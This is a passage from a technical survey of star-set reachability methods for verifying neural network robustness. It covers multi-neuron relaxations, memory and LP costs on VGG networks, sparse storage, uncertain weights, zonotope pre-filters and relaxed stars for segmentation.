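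Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced a general method of this kind, k-ReLU, in 2019. It groups up to k unstable neurons of a layer and computes the convex hull of their inputs and outputs together, in 2k dimensions. The verifier kPoly uses it. But k-ReLU is no better than the triangle relaxation for the maximum. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) point out in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that this network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has nothing to group it with and the bound stays at 1.5. It misses the constraint β ≤ 1 − y because y belongs to a stable neuron, which k-ReLU ignores.

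*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard algorithm needs several minutes to compute the exact hull for a group of four ReLU neurons. The paper's verifier, also called PRIMA, computes an approximate hull for such a group in under 50 milliseconds. It first encloses the group's possible inputs in a region defined by bounds on their sums and differences, which takes 26 constraints for three neurons. It then splits this region by the signs of the inputs, so that every ReLU is linear on each part. Finally, it rejoins the parts step by step, adding one output at a time and approximating the hull of each pair. This speed lets PRIMA use many overlapping groups, and groups of three worked best.

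Several of these methods were tested on the same benchmarks. The table gives the number of images that each method proved robust among the first 1,000 test images, for two MNIST networks (one with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the other with eight of 200) and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network.

| Method | MNIST, 5 × 100 | MNIST, 8 × 200 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 359 |
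| Triangle LP | 201 | 307 | 373 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 392 | 390 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 528 | 398 |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 399 |
| PRIMA | 510 | 624 | 446 |
| No attack found | 842 | 911 | 482 |

The triangle LP method in this table solves LPs for every neuron, so it is as precise as approx-star. On the 5 × 100 network, DeepPoly failed to prove robustness for 682 images on which no attack succeeded. The triangle LP proved 41 of these robust, OptC2V 269 and PRIMA 350. Approx-star would therefore also fail on most of the 682.

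Perhaps most surprisingly, FastC2V proved more images than the triangle LP on all three networks, and in far less time. On the 8 × 200 network it took 57 seconds per image, compared with 47 minutes for the triangle LP. On these networks, one well-chosen upper line helped more than the triangle's extra lower side. But on a larger MNIST network trained for verifiability, the triangle LP proved more images than FastC2V, 743 to 691.

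PRIMA's lead comes only partly from its joint constraints. On the fully connected networks, Müller and colleagues also tightened neuron bounds with LPs, and with a mixed-integer solver in the second ReLU layer.

### Choosing constraints for a star

A star can hold all of these constraints. The inputs and neuron values in them are affine functions of the predicate variables, so substituting those functions turns each constraint into one more row of Cα ≤ d. This adds no variables, and the star stays sound as long as the network's true values satisfy the constraint. But every row makes the later LPs larger, so the practical difficulty is finding a few useful constraints with little computation.

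Shmuel and Katz pick two or three unstable neurons from one layer that score highly on the measures verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. They combine these neurons' outputs with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. Two neurons allow 4 such combinations and three allow 20. To find a valid bound on a combination, the method computes one for each on-off pattern of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest. The method then solves LPs with these bounds as new constraints to tighten the other neurons' ranges. The verifier Marabou does this only at the start, in up to ten rounds, then continues with case splits and DeepPoly.

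On 344 robustness problems for MNIST networks with various activation functions, Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly alone and 301 with the selected constraints. When it generated constraints for groups of neurons throughout the network, it solved 94, because it ran out of time on most of the others. On one leaky-ReLU network with eight layers of 100 neurons, it solved 33 of 100 problems with DeepPoly alone, 98 with the selected constraints and none with constraints throughout the network. But on a network with ReLU, multiplication and softmax, constraints throughout the network worked better than selected ones, solving all 36 problems instead of 29.

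Mixed-integer solvers can also generate constraints, but Zhou and colleagues found that on large networks they may not return any before time runs out. Their own method, BICCOS, takes constraints from cases that a verifier has already settled. Suppose it has proved the property for all inputs that leave neurons 1 and 3 inactive. With the switches s₁ and s₃ from the mixed-integer program, which are 0 for an inactive neuron, it can add

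s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1

to all remaining cases. This costs almost nothing to find, but it is a different kind of constraint. It removes inputs that the network can really receive, on the grounds that they are safe. A star with this constraint would no longer contain every possible output, so a verifier could use it to finish the proof of that one property but not to check another.

### Limits of joint constraints

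Even unlimited computation would not make such relaxations exact. Mao and colleagues prove this for the strongest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which computes the convex hull of an entire layer at once. They also formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a hidden layer

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

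The layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the point (1, 1) halfway between them. Every convex set that contains the first two points also contains the third, so a single star for this layer has to include (1, 1), whatever constraints its predicate has. If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but the value at (1, 1) is 0, so no layer-by-layer relaxation can prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 increases the error from 1 to 1,000.

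Constraints that span several layers don't always remove the problem. For any fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which a relaxation covering that fraction loses precision. They take a network like the one above and separate its two halves with layers that only copy their input, adding enough of them that no constraint reaches from one half to the other. A relaxation that covers all the layers at once is exact, but it amounts to computing the convex hull of the whole network's graph, which already contains the answer. They call this limitation the universal convex barrier.

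Joint constraints can still give exact bounds where the triangle can't. Mao and colleagues show that, for every piecewise linear function and every input polytope, some ReLU network computes the function on that polytope and has exact bounds under the whole-layer hull. Their construction appends neurons that clip the output to its true range, which must be known in advance, so it can't serve as an algorithm for finding bounds. For the maximum of two numbers in [0, 1], it is enough to constrain one neuron's output jointly with all of its layer's inputs, rather than the whole layer at once. For d numbers, a network can take the maximum of the first two, compare it with the third, and continue this way with exact bounds at every step.

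## VGG image classifiers: memory and solving time as predicate variables accumulate

An ACAS Xu star has at most 305 predicate variables and 910 constraints, which any laptop can handle. The image classifier VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons, and in its first layer a single predicate variable can use more memory than an entire ACAS Xu star. Approx-star can analyse a network this large only if very few neurons are unstable, which depends mostly on the size of the input set.

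### Memory, number of LPs and size of each LP

If a layer has n neurons and its star has m predicate variables, the basis matrix contains nm numbers and takes 8nm bytes in double precision. For a 50-neuron layer of an ACAS Xu network, this is at most 50 × 305 × 8 = 122,000 bytes.

VGG16 takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first convolutional layer applies 64 filters at every position, so it has 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 neurons. One column of the basis matrix takes 25.7 MB there. Later layers are smaller:

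| VGG16 layers | Neurons per layer | One column | 1,000 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 × 64 | 3,211,264 | 25.7 MB | 25.7 GB |
| 112 × 112 × 128 | 1,605,632 | 12.8 MB | 12.8 GB |
| 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 6.4 MB | 6.4 GB |
| 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 3.2 MB | 3.2 GB |
| 14 × 14 × 512 | 100,352 | 0.8 MB | 0.8 GB |
| Fully connected | 4,096 | 0.03 MB | 0.03 GB |

Variables therefore use the most memory when they come from the input set or the first few ReLU layers. They also add computing time, because passing a star with m variables through an affine layer takes about as much work as running the layer on m + 1 images.

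Solving time also depends on the number of LPs. Solving two for every ReLU neuron in VGG16 would mean 27 million LPs. In their 2020 paper on image classifiers, Tran and colleagues estimate that at 0.01 seconds per LP, finding the exact ranges for a layer of 224 × 224 × 32 neurons would take about 10 hours. At that speed, all of VGG16 would take more than three days. NNV therefore computes rough bounds first and solves LPs only for the neurons whose sign is still uncertain.

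These LPs also get larger with depth. In an ACAS Xu network, the LPs for the second hidden layer have at most 55 variables, and those for the sixth have at most 255. Each unstable neuron adds one column and three rows to the constraint matrix. If the verifier stores every entry, the memory for this matrix grows with the square of the number of unstable neurons, from about 24 MB for 1,000 neurons to 2.4 GB for 10,000.

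Khachiyan proved in 1979 that LPs can be solved in time polynomial in their size. Practical solvers mostly use interior-point methods or the simplex method. An interior-point method usually needs a few dozen iterations, even for large problems, but each iteration solves a system of linear equations. If most entries of the system are nonzero, doubling the number of variables multiplies this work by about eight. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. Klee and Minty constructed LPs in 1972 on which a standard version visits exponentially many corners, but on practical problems it usually needs far fewer steps. It also suits stars because all LPs in a layer have the same constraints, so the solver can start each one from the corner where the last one ended.

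In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) likewise describe LP solving time as polynomial in the number of predicate variables. This rules out the exponential growth of exact analysis, but total solving time can still rise quickly. Doubling the number of unstable neurons doubles both the number of LPs and their size. Even if the time per LP were only proportional to its number of variables, the total time would quadruple.

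### The VGG16 and VGG19 experiments

For image classifiers, Tran and colleagues use a format called ImageStar, which stores the center and the basis columns as images so that a convolution can process each column like an ordinary image.

VGG networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. If more than one neuron in a block could be the largest, the method adds a predicate variable β for the maximum. Suppose the candidates are 4 + α and 3, with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. The new constraints are

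β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

The constant upper bound is loose. At α = −2 it allows β = 6, although the true maximum is 3. Writing the maximum as 3 + ReLU(1 + α) and applying the triangle relaxation would give β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α, which is exact at both ends of α's range.

For the main VGG test, Tran and colleagues took 20 photographs of bell peppers. The attack algorithm DeepFool changed each photograph until the network misclassified it. If D is the difference between the attacked image and the original, the input set contains the images

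original + (l + α)D, with 0 ≤ α ≤ δ.

Here l is the fraction of the attack already applied, between 0.96 and 0.98, and δ is either 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷. The set is a very short line segment starting at an image close to the fully attacked one, so the star has only one predicate variable, even though D may change every pixel. If all 150,528 colour values could vary independently, the basis matrix for the first layer would take 3.9 TB of memory, even before the first ReLU added any predicate variables.

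Approx-star proved VGG16 robust for 85% of the images in every setting, and VGG19 for 95% or 100%. The abstract-domain baseline, modelled on DeepPoly, had the same percentages because the input sets were too small for the star's extra constraint to make a difference. Approx-star took between 314 and 339 seconds per setting. The baseline was about as fast, except in two settings where it took 469 and 885 seconds.

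A second test compared approx-star with exact analysis on a single bell pepper image, using six values of l from 0.5 to about 0.99.

| Network | Approx-star | Exact analysis |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 12 input sets | 59–61 s, 12 proved | 64–68 s, 12 proved |
| VGG19, 12 input sets | 63–201 s, 8 proved, 4 unknown | 67–1,770 s, 8 proved, 4 false |

Approx-star proved every true property. The four it did not prove are false, and for one of them the exact analysis found an image that VGG19 classifies as a strawberry.

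Exact analysis can handle networks of this size because the input set is a line segment, which N neurons in the first layer can cut into at most N + 1 pieces, not 2^N. On VGG16 the exact method was hardly slower than approx-star, which suggests that very few neurons were unstable. The paper doesn't give the number of variables added, but the stars must have had fewer than about 2,600 full columns in the first layer, because that many would have filled the computer's 62.8 GiB of memory.

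In a VGG19 run with l = 0.5, the 18 ReLU layers and five max-pooling layers took most of the time because they require solving LPs. The convolutional and fully connected layers took little time. Tran and colleagues conclude that all verification methods, including theirs, scale to large networks only for small input sets. They calculate that with just 100 unstable neurons in the first ReLU layer of VGG19, storing the next layer's star would take about 2.4 GB of memory.

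### How larger perturbations increase the cost

A first-layer neuron with the value v on the original image has the range [v − εs, v + εs] if every input can change by up to ε and the absolute values of the neuron's weights add up to s. The neuron is unstable if |v| < εs. With v = 0.3 and s = 10, for example, it becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.03.

If the neurons' values are spread evenly around zero, the number of unstable neurons in this layer grows in proportion to ε. In deeper layers the number can grow faster, because the triangles from earlier layers widen the ranges further. Tripling ε should therefore at least triple the number of LPs, give each LP about three times as many added variables, and increase the total solving time at least ninefold once the LPs take up most of that time.

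Tran and colleagues tested three convolutional MNIST networks on 100 images each. They darkened every pixel with a brightness of at least d on a scale up to 255, and allowed its new value to be anything between zero and δ times the old one. For d = 240, this changed an average of 25 pixels per image and gave these total times for approx-star:

| Network | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.015 | Images proved |
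|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 26 s | 64 s | 119 s | 73, 72, 71 |
| Medium | 103 s | 705 s | 2,462 s | 90, 89, 88 |
| Large | 123 s | 477 s | 1,523 s | 99, 99, 99 |

Tripling δ made the analysis 4.6, 24 and 12 times slower, respectively, but barely reduced the number of proofs. The extra variables therefore made the analysis much slower long before they made it too imprecise.

Solving LPs for tighter ranges can save time overall, because a looser method's wider ranges make more neurons appear unstable. The abstract-domain baseline has one fewer constraint per unstable neuron than approx-star, but it ran out of memory in four of the nine settings for the large network, while approx-star completed all nine. On one image for the small network, with δ = 0.05, the zonotope method took 93 seconds and approx-star took 0.74 seconds. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the many variables that the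 zonotope method added.

Graph neural networks, which process data attached to the nodes and edges of a graph, show the same growth. Tumlin and colleagues analysed networks that predict the state of an electrical grid. For a grid with 118 nodes, the time per graph for one task rose from 1.3 seconds at ε = 10⁻⁵ to 84 seconds at ε = 10⁻². On a protein classification task, it rose from 8 to 98 seconds as ε increased from 0.005 to 0.02, while the number of proofs fell from 45 of 81 to none. The zonotope-based tool CORA took 0.16 to 0.22 seconds on the same graphs, with 37 proofs at the smallest ε and none at the largest.

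### SparseImageStar

Most entries of the basis matrix are zero in early layers. VGG16 uses 3 × 3 filters, so changing one colour value of one pixel affects at most 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 neurons in the first layer and at most 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 after the second convolution. A predicate variable from the first ReLU layer starts with a single nonzero entry and has at most 576 after the next convolution. An ordinary ImageStar still stores all 3.2 million entries of each column.

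In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues present a verification tool whose SparseImageStar format stores only the nonzero entries. It flattens each image into one column and stores the columns in one of two standard sparse formats. The coordinate format (COO) records a row, a column and a value for every nonzero entry. The compressed row format (CSR) groups the entries by row, so it doesn't repeat the row number for each one.

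Flattening an image separates neighboring pixels, which makes convolution harder. StarV calculates how each filter weight shifts an entry's position, so it can apply the convolution to the sparse data without rebuilding the images.

For a VGG16 problem with 20 attacked pixels, SparseImageStar needed at most 38.91 MB and the ordinary ImageStar up to 0.59 GB. The ImageStar figure is close to the 0.54 GB expected from the sizes of its 20 columns and center in the first layer. SparseImageStar therefore used about 15 times less memory, although the paper reports a factor of 18. Even perfectly sparse columns would not raise this factor much, because the center has few zeros and takes 25.7 MB by itself in double precision.

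Tran and colleagues then varied between 200 and 3,000 pixels of an image of corn, each by up to 0.001/255, or a thousandth of one brightness level. SparseImageStar proved all four properties:

| Attacked pixels | Variables in the output star | Time with CSR | Time with COO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 358 | 643 s | 871 s |
| 400 | 642 | 1,089 s | 1,543 s |
| 1,000 | 1,613 | 2,512 s | 4,077 s |
| 3,000 | 4,871 | 7,709 s | 17,362 s |

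"Pixel" must mean a single colour value here, because three variables per pixel would already give 600 variables in the first row. The ReLU and max-pooling layers therefore added 158, 242, 613 and 1,871 variables. In the largest problem, fewer than 0.02% of the network's 13.6 million ReLU neurons were unstable. The attack covers many pixels but changes each one so little that almost every neuron's input keeps the same sign.

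StarV's ordinary ImageStar and NNV both ran out of memory on all four problems, on a computer with 125.7 GB. This is plausible for 3,000 pixels, because the input variables alone require 77 GB in the first layer. For 200 pixels they require only 5.1 GB, so something else must have caused the failure, such as temporary copies during the convolutions.

The star-based tool nnenum proved the two smaller problems in 744 and 1,355 seconds, but timed out on the third and ran out of memory on the fourth. α,β-CROWN reached the 12-hour limit on all four, and the related β-CROWN proved only the smallest, in 7.4 hours. These three tools ran on a version of VGG16 with ReLUs in place of the max-pooling layers, so their times are not directly comparable with SparseImageStar's. A DeepPoly implementation ran out of memory on every problem, but this isn't a limit of DeepPoly itself, because the Scepter system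 later completed a DeepPoly analysis of VGG16.

The matrix operations probably took more time than the LPs. From the smallest to the largest problem, the number of variables grew by a factor of 13.6 and the CSR time by a factor of 12. If LPs had taken most of the time, the total should have grown much faster, since both their number and their size increased. CSR and COO also represent the same star, so they should lead to the same LPs, but COO took 9,650 seconds longer on the largest problem.

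On small networks, sparse storage can slow the analysis. For the large MNIST network with d = 250 and δ = 0.005, StarV took 0.19 seconds with ordinary ImageStars, 0.53 with CSR and 0.69 with COO.

Columns have more nonzero entries deeper in the network because each convolution spreads a variable's effect over a wider area, but the layers also shrink. In VGG16's fully connected layers, even 4,871 columns with no zeros would take only 160 MB. Sparse storage does not reduce the number of predicate variables, however, so the LPs stay the same size.

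### Uncertain weights

Uncertainty about a network's weights can add far more variables than uncertainty about its input. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses stars to verify networks whose weights may change slightly, for example because of hardware faults or rounding. It keeps the input image fixed and lets each weight vary within an interval.

An error eᵢⱼ in the weight from input j to neuron i changes the neuron's value by xⱼeᵢⱼ. The input value xⱼ is known, so this change is linear in eᵢⱼ, and a star can represent it exactly with one predicate variable per weight. But the first fully connected layer of VGG19 has 102,760,448 weights and 4,096 neurons, so a full basis matrix with one column per weight would take 3.4 TB.

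ModelStar can reduce this to one variable per neuron by adding up the errors that affect each neuron. If each weight can change by up to ε, neuron i changes by at most ε∑|xⱼ| in either direction. In a fully connected layer, no two neurons share a weight, so their errors are independent and this step loses no precision. The basis matrix shrinks to 4,096 columns and 134 MB.

In a convolutional layer, many neurons share each weight. Suppose a weight with error e multiplies an input of 1 for one neuron and an input of 2 for another. Their values change by e and 2e, so the possible changes form a line segment. If each neuron has its own error variable, the possible changes form a rectangle, which includes changes that no single value of e can cause.

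Merging variables can cause a large loss of precision. Zubair and colleagues tested a convolutional MNIST network on 20 images, perturbing one layer at a time. They measured each perturbation as a percentage of the difference between the layer's largest and smallest weight. For the first two layers, with 72 and 1,152 weights, they kept one variable per weight and proved all images safe up to perturbations of 0.5% and 0.2%. For the next three layers, they used one variable per neuron, and the limits fell to about 0.05%, 0.04% and 0.03%. They attribute the drop mainly to merging the variables.

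Perturbing the second layer also made the analysis slower than perturbing the first, even though the star passed through one fewer ReLU layer, because the star started with 1,152 variables instead of 72.

If two layers have uncertain weights, the second multiplies the uncertain output of the first by its own uncertain weights. The product contains nonlinear terms such as αe, which a star cannot represent exactly. ModelStar encloses all these terms in a box with one variable per neuron. For an incoming star with m variables and a layer with n neurons and q independent weight errors, the new star has up to m + n + q variables.

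Analyzing VGG19 with a 1% perturbation of the first fully connected layer took an average of 120 minutes per image on a 64-core computer with 512 GB of memory. The resulting star starts with up to 4,096 predicate variables, and the two ReLU layers that follow can add up to 8,192 more. Zubair and colleagues did not perturb VGG19's convolutional layers because of the memory and the number of linear programs this would require.

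Larger perturbations sometimes made the analysis faster in the last layers of an MNIST network. The verifier stops checking as soon as the star overlaps the unsafe region for one wrong class, which happens early when the perturbation is large.

### Recurrent networks and control loops

A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same layer at every time step, using its previous output as an additional input:

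hₜ = ReLU(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b).

If the layer has H neurons and each step has p uncertain inputs, a star that keeps every variable has up to T(p + H) variables after T steps. With 50 neurons, five uncertain inputs per step and 20 steps, that is up to 1,100 variables and 3,200 constraints.

The basis matrix has only 50 rows and takes at most 440 kB, so memory is a much smaller problem than in VGG16. Solving the LPs takes the most time. There are up to 100 per step, and they grow from five variables in the first step to as many as 1,050 in the last. Doubling the sequence length doubles the number of LPs and roughly doubles their average size.

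Predicate variables also accumulate when a network controls a physical system. At each step, the network takes the system's state as input and outputs a command, which determines the next state. A controller with 300 ReLU neurons can add 300 variables per step, or 6,000 in 20 steps.

A verifier can stop predicate variables from accumulating by replacing the star with a box around the current state, which needs only one variable per coordinate. But the next step would start from a larger set, and the errors could build up.

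In LSTM and GRU networks, two common types of recurrent network, StarV can take the less drastic step of removing predicate variables according to their depth. Tran and colleagues tested this on MNIST networks with perturbations in two time steps. The version that computed ranges with LPs proved the most cases, while the one that removed variables and used estimated ranges needed less memory but proved the fewest.

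Star methods were faster than earlier verifiers on simpler recurrent networks, despite the accumulating variables. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that its exact method was 10 times faster than existing methods and its over-approximation was 100 to 5,000 times faster.

A verifier could sometimes avoid adding new variables by reusing old ones. In some of the graph networks that Tumlin and colleagues studied, the same edge data, such as the properties of a power line, enter at every layer. Their method adds a new set of variables for these data each time. This is sound, but it allows the same power line to have different properties in different layers. Reusing the original variables would keep the star smaller and could make it tighter. In their tests on power grids, including uncertain edge data made the analysis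 1.1 to 2.9 times slower.

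## Zonotope pre-filtering and relaxed stars: solving fewer linear programs

Approx-star needs exact bounds only for unstable neurons, because the bounds of a stable neuron never enter the star. The basic method solves two LPs for every neuron to find out which ones are unstable. A faster stability test can avoid many of these LPs without losing precision. A verifier can also skip LPs for some unstable neurons, but this makes their triangles larger.

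### The zonotope pre-filter

*Verification of piecewise deep neural networks* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) gives each star an outer zonotope, a zonotope that contains the star. At each neuron, the verifier first computes the zonotope's range, which takes only a sum of absolute values. If this range lies on one side of zero, the neuron is stable and needs no LP. Otherwise, the verifier solves LPs over the star as usual.

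Take the square −1 ≤ α₁, α₂ ≤ 1 with its corner cut off by α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. A zonotope can't store the cut, so the outer zonotope is the full square. Suppose a layer has four neurons:

| Neuron's input | Range over the zonotope | Exact range over the star | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ − α₂ + 3 | [1, 5] | [1, 5] | Stable, no LP |
| α₁ + α₂ + 2.5 | [0.5, 4.5] | [0.5, 3.5] | Stable, no LP |
| α₁ + α₂ − 1 | [−3, 1] | [−3, 0] | Stable, but only an LP shows it |
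| α₁ + α₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 1] | Unstable, needs both LPs |

The filter reduces the number of LPs from eight to four. The verifier can skip one of those four as well, because once the solver finds that the third neuron's maximum is 0, the neuron is known to be inactive and there is no need to compute its minimum.

The zonotope's upper bound for the second neuron is too high by 1, but this doesn't affect the new star. An active neuron passes through the ReLU unchanged, so neither 4.5 nor 3.5 appears in the star. More generally, the zonotope contains the star, so each neuron's exact range lies inside its zonotope range. If the zonotope range is on one side of zero, the exact range is too, and the verifier makes the same update whether or not it solves the LPs. LPs still determine every triangle, so the analysis ends with the same star as it would without the filter.

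The verifier updates the zonotope by applying each affine map to it and using the DeepZ step at each unstable neuron. It can build DeepZ's parallelogram over the range that the LPs found, which makes the zonotope tighter than one from a separate zonotope analysis. The verifier must also store a second matrix about as large as the star's basis matrix.

VeriVITAL's 2020 version of NNV used a simpler estimate that needs no second matrix. It lets each predicate variable take any value in its own range and ignores the other constraints. Neither estimate is always tighter. In the small network with outputs y₁ = β − α/2 and y₂ = β, the simple estimate gives [−0.5, 1.5] and [0, 1], while the zonotope gives [0, 0.5] and [−0.5, 1]. If the next layer has neurons with inputs y₁ + 0.2 and y₂ + 0.2, both are stable. The zonotope proves this only for the first neuron and the simple estimate only for the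 second, so computing both estimates avoids solving an LP for either neuron.

Tran and colleagues report that the pre-filter greatly reduces the number of LPs, and that their methods ran 20 to 1,400 times faster than Reluplex. Because Reluplex is a different verifier, those speedups don't isolate the filter's effect. LP counts with and without the filter are more informative.

### Hexatopes, octatopes and LP counts

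Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, counted the LPs and tried to build better filters. Hexatopes and octatopes are stars that allow only simple constraints. A hexatope can limit single variables and differences, such as α₁ − α₂ ≤ b. An octatope can also limit sums, such as α₁ + α₂ ≤ b. An octatope could therefore store the cut square exactly and would settle the third neuron in the example, which the zonotope could not settle.

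The simpler constraints also make optimisation easier. Suppose α₁ − α₂ ≤ 2, α₂ − α₃ ≤ 3 and α₁ − α₃ ≤ 7. Adding the first two constraints gives α₁ − α₃ ≤ 5, and this bound is exact. Finding it is the same as finding the shortest path from node 3 to node 1 in a network where each constraint is a link and its right-hand side is the link's length. For a general objective, the dual is a minimum-cost flow problem, which means finding the cheapest way to send goods from several sources to several destinations. For octatopes, the method first replaces each variable with two, which turns constraints on sums into constraints on differences.

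Flow problems have strongly polynomial algorithms, whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. As of 2024, nobody knew such an algorithm for general LPs, so hexatopes and octatopes had a theoretical advantage over general stars.

Bak and colleagues tested the filters in an exact star analysis of seven ACAS Xu cases, using properties 3 and 4. An exact analysis splits the star at unstable neurons, and each split adds a constraint that a zonotope can't store. The verifier can ignore the constraint, which loosens the filter, or shrink the filter to fit the new star more closely, which requires solving additional LPs. The table gives the total counts for all seven cases.

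| Filter | LPs for neuron ranges | LPs for shrinking the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 465,938 | 0 | 465,938 |
| Zonotope, never shrunk | 65,431 | 0 | 65,431 |
| Zonotope, shrunk after splits | 23,574 | 83,968 | 107,542 |
| Hexatope, shrunk after splits | 19,389 | 252,063 | 271,452 |
| Octatope, shrunk after splits | 18,907 | 756,186 | 775,093 |

The plain zonotope eliminates 86% of the LPs. Each better filter leaves fewer LPs to solve for the neurons, but maintaining the filter requires so many LPs that the total rises. The octatope needs more LPs in total than an analysis with no filter. The zonotope that ignores the splits has the lowest total in all seven cases.

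Some of the octatope's LPs may be avoidable. With five input variables, an octatope has at most 50 different constraints, compared with 10 for a box and 30 for a hexatope. That is at most five times as many as a box, but the octatope needed nine times as many shrinking LPs as the zonotope. The conversion to differences writes each two-variable constraint twice, which would account for the extra LPs. Without these duplicates, the total would be about 440,000 LPs, still almost seven times the plain zonotope's.

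The flow solver also performed poorly. In one case, a flow algorithm from a Python library took about 1.9 milliseconds per call and failed on 0.65% of calls, while the commercial LP solver Gurobi took 0.17 milliseconds per call. Bak and colleagues expect flow solvers to improve, since LP solvers have had far more engineering work.

Of the 465,938 LPs in the unfiltered runs, only 13,271 concerned unstable neurons. An exact analysis could skip even those, because it only needs to establish that a neuron takes both signs, which two sample points can prove. Approx-star can't skip them without losing precision, because it needs the exact values of l and u to construct the smallest triangle.

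Approx-star would also lose precision if it replaced the star itself with a hexatope or octatope. In the small network, the triangle has the constraints β ≥ 0, β ≥ α and β ≤ (α + 1)/2. A hexatope can store the first two but not the third, because the coefficients of α and β in the third have different magnitudes. The tightest constraints it can use instead are β ≤ 1 and β − α ≤ 1. These allow β = 1 at α = 0, where the triangle allows at most 0.5, so the upper bound on y₁ = β − α/2 rises from 0.5 to 1. An octatope gives the same bound, since the point (0, 1) also satisfies all the sum constraints that hold on the triangle.

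### Relaxed stars

After filtering, most of the remaining LPs are for neurons that are unstable or close to it. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal et al., 2021) introduced relaxed stars to skip some of these too. The user chooses a relaxation factor between 0 and 1, which is the share of undecided neurons that keep their estimated bounds. If 1,000 neurons in a layer are undecided, a factor of 0 requires 2,000 LPs and gives the ordinary approx-star, a factor of 0.5 requires 1,000 LPs, and a factor of 1 requires none.

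Every relaxed neuron still gets a predicate variable and three constraints, but the triangle may be too large. For the neuron z = α₁ + α₂ on the cut square, the exact range is [−2, 1] and the estimate is [−2, 2]. The upper sides are

β ≤ (z + 2)/3 with the LP bounds and β ≤ (z + 2)/2 with the estimate.

At z = 0, the largest possible β rises from 2/3 to 1. At z = 1, the exact triangle allows only the true output, 1, while the larger one allows any value from 1 to 1.5.

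The star's predicate still contains α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, so z can't exceed 1 and the star covers only part of the larger triangle. The area of possible pairs (z, β) grows from 1 to 1.75, compared with 2 for the full triangle over [−2, 2]. Keeping this constraint is an advantage over an analysis that passes only estimated ranges from layer to layer.

Skipping an LP can also create work later. Suppose the next layer has a neuron with input β − 1.2. With the exact triangle, its maximum input is −0.2, so the neuron is inactive. With the larger triangle, the maximum is 0.3, so the neuron becomes unstable and adds a variable to every later LP. A high relaxation factor can therefore make a deep network slower to analyse, because skipping LPs in early layers can mean solving more and larger ones in later layers.

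The verifier also needs a rule for choosing which neurons get LPs. It can choose those with the widest estimated ranges (the range rule) or those with the largest triangles (the area rule). Suppose one neuron has the estimated range [−0.1, 2] and another has [−1, 1]. The first ranks higher under the range rule, with a width of 2.1 compared with 2, but the second ranks higher under the area rule, with a triangle area of 0.5 compared with 0.1. The area rule makes more sense here, since the first neuron is almost always active and its triangle rises at most 0.1 above the ReLU.

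But neither rule accounts for how much an LP would improve the estimate. If the input set is a box, the estimates in the first layer are already exact, so LPs there can't improve them, however large the triangles are. The rules also don't account for how strongly the output depends on each neuron.

### Semantic segmentation

Tran and colleagues developed relaxed stars for semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. Their experiments used M2NIST, a dataset of images that each contain several handwritten digits. They measured the percentage of pixels whose class the verifier could prove robust, along with a robust version of intersection-over-union (IoU), the usual accuracy score for segmentation. IoU divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover.

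These segmentation networks are hard for star methods because their outputs are large. An M2NIST image has 64 × 84 = 5,376 pixels, and with 11 classes the network computes 59,136 scores. Proving every pixel robust means comparing the right class with the ten wrong ones at each pixel, which makes 53,760 comparisons. With one LP per comparison and 0.01 seconds per LP, this would take about nine minutes even if the hidden layers needed no LPs. Relaxing the hidden layers doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. The verifier could compare score ranges instead, but it would then lose the relations between scores.

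Tran and colleagues found that relaxation saved significant time on networks where ReLU layers took up most of the running time, including ordinary image classifiers. Relaxation saves little when affine layers take up most of the time, because it does not shrink the basis matrix.

The network's design also made a large difference. The networks that combined high accuracy with good verification results had few ReLU layers, and they used average pooling to shrink the image and transposed convolution to enlarge it. Average pooling and transposed convolution are affine, so unlike max pooling they add no variables.

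VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for NNV, uses a relaxation factor of 0.5 on an M2NIST image whose pixels can each change by 0.005. If all 5,376 pixels vary, the basis matrix for the output scores takes 2.5 GB before any ReLU adds a variable. One of the tutorial's networks, for street scenes from the CamVid dataset, has 720 × 960 × 12 outputs, so each column of its basis matrix takes 66 MB. Changing the relaxation factor doesn't reduce this memory use. According to VeriVITAL, both NNV's star analysis and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on large segmentation networks.

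For these networks, NNV offers conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. It runs the network on random perturbed images and builds a set of outputs from the results. With a coverage of 0.99, this set should contain the output for at least 99% of random perturbed images, at a confidence level the user chooses. The method took 210 seconds at this coverage on a network with 65.9 million parameters, and nine minutes at a coverage of 0.999 on the CamVid network. But an attacker doesn't choose images at random, and the remaining 1% or 0.1% may include images that fool the network.

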